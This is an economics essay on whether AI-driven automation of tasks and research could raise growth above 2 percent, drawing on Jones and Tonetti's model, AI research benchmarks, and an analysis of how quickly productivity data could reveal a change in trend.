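Artificial intelligence could delay the slowdown or prevent it. A tool that permanently doubles what each researcher can do would delay it by the 23 years shown in the table. But if machines can replace researchers entirely, research effort can grow as fast as people can build and run the machines, even while the population shrinks. Of the possibilities Jones considers, only this one could keep frontier growth at 2 percent indefinitely.

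## Whether automation can raise growth above 2 percent

American businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but a smaller share of private business income goes to information technology. Jones and Tonetti report that this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew.

A technology's share of income determines how much the next improvement adds to output. If computers account for 3 percent of income, making them 10 percent better adds about 0.3 percent to output. As a technology gets cheaper and its share shrinks, later improvements add less. Electricity, engines and computers could therefore transform one kind of work after another while growth stayed near 2 percent. For automation to raise growth, machines have to take over new tasks faster than the tasks already automated shrink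 as a share of income.

### How much automation has contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production needs many tasks, and either machines or people do each one, whichever costs less. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like a car and its four wheels. If σ is 1, a task that gets cheaper keeps the same share of spending. If σ is between 0 and 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, as computers have, and every task is a weak link that can hold back total output.

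Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and two recent papers find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Those figures are upper limits for σ, because they also reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

Switching a task to a machine saves almost nothing at first. Suppose a worker does a task for $20, a machine could do it for $25, and the machine's cost falls 5 percent a year. The firm switches after about four years, when both cost $20. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the task for $12. The gain from automation comes from this yearly fall in cost, which would not have happened with a worker.

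This gives a simple equation for total factor productivity:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline is the rate at which people improve, plus every other source of TFP growth. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 percentage points and a machine advantage of 3.6 points.

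They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. Rapid progress in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth, and TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower.

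The loss is smaller in individual industries, partly because most of those calculations hold automation fixed only from 1987 onward. It is 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail trade and 20 percent in computers. All these figures rest on the assumption that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly without new tasks for the machines to do.

As in Benjamin Jones and Liu's model, a century of automation kept growth going, and only faster automation would have raised the rate.

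### The estimate that came from ChatGPT

There are no official statistics on which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks in an industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did each year.

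The historical result depends heavily on that rate. If the true rate were half as high, the baseline would rise from −0.1 to 1.1 points and the estimated machine advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The minimum loss from freezing automation would drop from 87 percent of TFP growth to a few percent. The choice of σ matters less, but still considerably. The loss is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen without new automation.

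The estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and they warned that the use of ChatGPT was the weakest part of their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, put the share at around half. The March version gives 87 percent. The argument that growth needs newly automated tasks is more convincing than any of these numbers.

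### What infinitely productive machines would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs. Those tasks no longer limit output, but the others still do. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that share pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do.

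| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of costs (s) | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 19% | 50% |

The gains grow quickly as σ rises. At a σ of 0.75, automating half of all labour would more than triple output. The same formula explains the earlier disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson over what would happen if AI did half of all tasks. If those tasks make up half of all costs, Jones's 50 percent gain corresponds to a σ of about 0.37 and Davidson's fourfold increase to a σ of 0.67. The published estimates support Jones's figure, especially if they are upper limits.

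Even the gains in the cautious estimates could raise growth above 2 percent for a time. A 19 percent gain spread over twenty years adds about 0.9 points a year, and a 50 percent gain adds 2 points. But these gains would add to 2 percent growth only if the older sources of growth continued, and past automation was one of them. Growth would also fall back once the gain was complete, as it did after the information technology revival.

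The formula probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it leaves out what the people who used to do that work could produce in other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would rise from 19 to 48 percent with σ at 0.3, and output would double with σ at 0.5. Most accountants could not immediately do electrical work as well as electricians do, so the true figure lies somewhere in between.

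### Fifty years of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti's simulations add the feedback between automation and research. Research is funded from output, and λ is 1 and φ is −2, as before.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. That is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy by then, but it implies extremely fast growth beforehand.

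In slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth is slightly faster in the first simulation and considerably faster in the second, where it reaches 13 percent.

Whether machines ever do the last few tasks makes surprisingly little difference at first. Jones and Tonetti try three versions, in which machines never do 3 percent of tasks, eventually do all of them, or get ever closer to doing all of them. In the first simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but falls towards 0.5 percent a year if some tasks always need people, because output then depends on how quickly people improve at those tasks.

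The main difference between the two simulations is the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 percent. If Φ is below 1, the feedback fades and growth per person settles at

eventual growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. It can be estimated from the rate of automation:

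Φ ≈ (growth of people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

The lower two rows of the table use Jones and Tonetti's values for Φ. The upper two apply their formula to slower automation, using annual growth rates of 0.5 percent for people's productivity, 3 percent for output and 1 percent for population.

| Remaining tasks automated each year (%) | Φ | Eventual growth per person (% a year) |
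|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 1.05 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 4 | 2.06 | Explosive |

A rate of 1.05 percent would sustain 2 percent growth forever. A rate of 1.7 percent would eventually raise growth to 19 percent, but only after a very long time. ChatGPT's estimate could easily be wrong by more than the difference between those two rates, so the simulation is weak evidence that past automation was already fast enough to make growth accelerate.

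The acceleration up to 2075 also comes partly from the fading of a drag on productivity that the model does not explain. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, so a baseline of −0.1 percent implies that everything else has been lowering productivity by 0.6 percent a year. They also assume that this drag slowly fades to zero. Removing it completely would add 0.6 points to growth, slightly more than the whole increase from 2 to 2.5 percent.

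### Why others expect a faster acceleration

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) consider feedback across several research sectors, where progress in one can speed up research in another. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't separate feedback within AI research from feedback through the whole economy.

Software and chip improvements can accelerate progress together even when neither could alone. For example, suppose AI does all software and chip research, and the amount of research it can do is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. Doubling research effort eventually makes software 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as powerful. Neither improvement alone would double research effort again, so each feedback loop would fade by itself. Together they multiply research effort by 1.6 × 1.4, or 2.24, which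 is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates.

Studying each sector separately could therefore miss an acceleration. But the example assumes that AI needs no help from people in either sector, and it leaves out the time needed to build chip factories. Faster progress in software and chips would also raise total output only as quickly as other industries found uses for the improvements.

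Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also criticises the model's single stock of ideas. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but firms would have strong incentives to direct research at the tasks holding them back. Coey adds that the calibration uses more than forty years of data and gives no special weight to the last few, when AI improved fastest. AI may also change research productivity, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

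The point about incentives is weaker than it first appears, because firms have always had good reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate already reflects those efforts. Coey's point about recent data is stronger, since a change that began in 2022 would barely affect a rate averaged over 1950 to 2023. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

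The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the slow simulation assumes slow automation. It expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. In that case σ would hardly matter for labour, because human work would no longer limit output.

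Machines did about 81 percent of tasks in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimate. To reach 99 percent by 2030, as forecast, they would have to take over about 34 percent of the remaining tasks every year, about 20 times the historical rate and eight times the rate in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor relies on rapid progress in AI benchmarks, most of which test cognitive work, and on early results in robot dexterity. But Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the DARPA driverless race of 2005. That is a reasonable warning that the last few difficult cases in a job can take a long time to automate, but a machine that learns many jobs at once might not need twenty years for each.

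### AI systems that do research

Research tasks matter most to this argument because automating them would speed up all other discoveries. Recent tests show very fast progress in some parts of research and much less in others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. This efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that.

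The quality of the models' final solutions improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no solution with a truly new component among 540 that the models submitted. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so this is only weak evidence of a human advantage. The problems came with clear scores and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, although with so few problems chance could explain the drop.

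If the three-month doubling continued and applied equally to research at the leading AI companies, the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration from better experimental judgement alone would rise from 51 to 88 percent in one published forecasting model. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. Frontier research uses far more computing power than the single chip in their test, and nobody knows whether the improvement carries over.

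AI is also making human researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot on one task and compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

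Results on ordinary research work are less favourable. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models met an average of 65 percent of Epoch's requirements. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

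Choosing what to study also remains difficult for AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Jones similarly observes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

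The cost-share formula gives a rough idea of how much these remaining tasks matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at part of research and people do the rest as before. The table shows how much total research output increases and, with φ at −2, how much this eventually raises income per person.

| Share of research costs automated | Research multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Income multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Research multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Income multiplied by (σ = 0.5) |
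|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 1.9 | 100 | 4.6 |

With σ at 0.5, automating half of research would eventually raise income by about as much as 12 years of 2 percent growth, and the gain would arrive over many decades. Automating 90 percent would raise it by about as much as 38 years of growth, and going from 90 to 99 percent would add about as much again. An AI system that designs and runs experiments very well may therefore raise growth less than a later one that can also choose the questions.

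## How soon a change in the trend would show in the data

American output per hour grows a little over 2 percent in an average year, but growth of half a percent or 4 percent in a single year is not unusual. If automation raised the underlying rate by a percentage point, the first few years of faster growth could easily look like luck.

### How many years it takes

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) puts the standard deviation of annual growth in output per hour at 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Growth in income per person probably varies a little more, because employment also falls in recessions, so 2 points is a reasonable figure for its standard deviation.

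Call this standard deviation σ. If good and bad years come independently, average growth over n years has a standard error of σ ÷ √n. A change of D points then stands two standard errors clear of the old rate, about the usual threshold for ruling out chance, after

n = (2σ ÷ D)²

years.

| Rise in growth (points a year) | Years if σ = 1.5 | Years if σ = 2 | Who expects a rise of about this size |
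|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | People who think AI will work like earlier information technology |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | Jones and Tonetti, in their fast simulation, by the late 2020s |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | People who expect explosive growth, in its early stages |

A 10-point jump in growth would take one or two quarters to see, because GDP figures are quarterly and come out about a month after the quarter ends. It would count as a change in the trend only if it were more than a rebound from a slump.

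The other times are optimistic too. They assume that we know the old rate exactly and that growth changes all at once. Even then, the chance of seeing the change by the date in the table is only 50 percent. Reaching an 80 percent chance takes about twice as long.

Gradual changes are much harder to see. If growth drifts by m points each year, the drift stands two standard errors clear after about

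(48σ² ÷ m²)^(1/3)

years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth rises by half a point over about fifty years, so m is 0.01, and detecting it takes about a century with σ at 1.5. The view that rising inputs have held growth up also implies a slow change. If growth fell evenly from 2 to 0.3 percent over fifty years, we would need about 45 years of data to be confident of the decline, by which time it would be nearly over. Hanson's growth modes are the opposite case, with no change at all for a long time and then one too large to miss.

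### How late forecasters noticed earlier changes

Productivity growth slowed in about 1973, but the Council of Economic Advisers took six years to recognise the full size of the slowdown. It had put the trend at 2.8 percent, and it lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979 (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*).

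The revival that began in 1995 took about five. These are the estimates of long-run growth in output per hour that three forecasters published at the start of each year, in percent:

| Year | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
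| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Poor data caused much of the delay. Forecasters who missed the acceleration in 1997 were reading the available numbers correctly. In January 1997, official figures showed that output per hour had grown only 0.7 percent in 1996. Two years later, the figure for 1996 was 2.5 percent.

Edge and her co-authors found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour very well:

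new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If growth rises permanently by 1 point, this rule raises the estimate by about 0.12 points in the first year and by a total of half a point after six years. A faster rule would have detected the revival sooner, but it would also have misclassified ordinary booms as new trends more often. Even with data up to 2003, one standard test for a single break in output per hour since 1948 gave a result that would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time.

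Forecasters accepted the revival only about four years before it ended. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes that economists moved quickly between opposite views of the long-run growth rate, and concludes that the rate changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

More recent work suggests that better statistics would help only a little. Goto and colleagues built a model that accounts for data revisions, but its early estimates still showed changes in trend a few years late and sometimes showed false changes around recessions. Complete, revised data for a given year remove only about a third of the uncertainty (measured as a variance) about that year's trend in output per hour. Twelve more years of growth figures bring the reduction to about three quarters, which still leaves a typical error half as large as at the start.

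Estimates of underlying growth in a past year can keep changing for even longer. Official figures consistently showed that total factor productivity grew about 3 percent in 2010. But the Congressional Budget Office first put underlying growth that year at 1.2 percent, later at 0.6 percent, and in 2021 at 3.0 percent, because it revised its view of how much of the growth was a temporary recovery.

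### American growth in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its revised release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised this to 2.4 percent. Growth in 2024 was 2.7 percent.

The quarterly figures look much more dramatic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualized GDP growth in the third quarter at 4.3 percent, and output per hour grew at a 4.9 percent rate. But Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026) reports GDP growth of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, followed by 2.5 and 2.2 percent. The four quarters average 2.3 percent, which is below the 3.1 percent average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows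 more in Q3* (2026), though the population also used to grow faster.

Data revisions alone could change this picture. Chinn (2026) notes in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* that the estimate of third-quarter GDP growth rose by 0.9 percentage points in a month. In Goto and colleagues' data, the first and final figures for a full year's growth in output per hour typically differ by about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the change in trend many people are looking for.

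Rising investment can also look like a productivity trend. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it productively. Such spending boosts GDP growth only while it keeps rising.

The AI boom has so far raised American GDP only slightly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Data centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The building boom has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Spread over the time since the boom began in mid-2024, this is about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The effect on output per hour should be even smaller,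 because some of the extra output came from people working more.

Furman warns that this is one model, and it depends on his assumption that 75 percent of the investment is imported. His estimate also leaves out any gain in productivity from using AI. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Capital deepening may also account for some of the recent growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that TFP did not cause the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

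The business cycle is harder to rule out. In the year to the third quarter, business output grew 2.6 percent while hours worked rose only 0.2 percent. Firms may have found better methods, or they may be temporarily meeting strong demand without hiring, as many did after the 2001 recession. A rise in inventories also explains much of why GDP growth improved between the second and third quarters. Goods count as output when firms make them, so growth can fall back if firms later cut production while they sell the stock.

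Even a lasting improvement might have little to do with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on economy-wide productivity and that the recent pickup probably began before generative AI spread. Furman, also in the Yicai article, estimates that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year.

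### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can also be improving while the figures are weak. The time employees spend working out how to use AI is an investment that mostly goes unrecorded, as did the reorganisations of the 1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls below its true path and later rises above it.

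Suppose a share s of all working time goes into this kind of unrecorded investment. Then

measured growth ≈ true growth − (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − s)

If s rises from zero to 5 percent over five years, measured growth understates true growth by about 1 percentage point a year. If s then stays at 5 percent, measured growth is correct again, but the measured level of productivity is still too low. When firms finish reorganising and s falls back to zero, measured growth is too high for a while, and the benefits of the new methods raise it further.

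Furman says some firms are in the dip now, because they have hired people to experiment with AI but have not yet learned to use it well. He thinks that most firms have not adopted it on a large scale and that perhaps 10 percent have already made large gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. The J-curve would produce this result, but so would executives overestimating what AI has done for them.

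The J-curve could plausibly hide a 1-percentage-point rise in growth for several years, but not explosive growth. For true growth of 30 percent a year to be measured as 2 percent, the share of work that produces recorded output would have to shrink by more than a fifth every year. After three years, over half of all work would go into unrecorded investment.

### What the figures can exclude

Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. With σ at 1.5, the standard error of the difference between the two recent periods is

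1.5 × √(1/6.75 + 1/12) = 0.72

The 0.8-point improvement is therefore only 1.1 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. Even if growth stayed at 2.3 percent forever, the difference from those twelve years alone would never reach two standard errors, because twelve years are too few to establish the old rate.

The two-standard-error range around average business productivity growth since 2019 is about 1.1 to 3.5 percent a year. A stable mode near 2 percent is well within that range. The data are also consistent with a continued trend of 1.5 percent and some good luck, or with the start of another temporary revival like that of 1995. Additive growth implies about 1.2 percent a year now, near the bottom of the range. But that figure is for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly than in business, so the recent data count only slightly against additive growth.

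Even data through the end of the decade may not show whether the trend has changed. Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a $400 bet on how fast productivity will grow in the 2020s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Over ten years, chance typically moves average annual growth up or down by about half a percentage point, which could be enough to decide a close bet.

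The figures rule out explosive growth having already begun in the United States, though it could still begin later. A single year of 2.4 percent growth in output per hour makes an underlying rate above about 5.5 percent very unlikely.

Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation is the forecast that new data could test soonest. It starts with income per person growing 4.2 percent a year, about 2 points more than actual growth over the past year. That gap is only a little over one standard error, so it's too early to reject the simulation. Two or three more years like the last one would be strong evidence against it.
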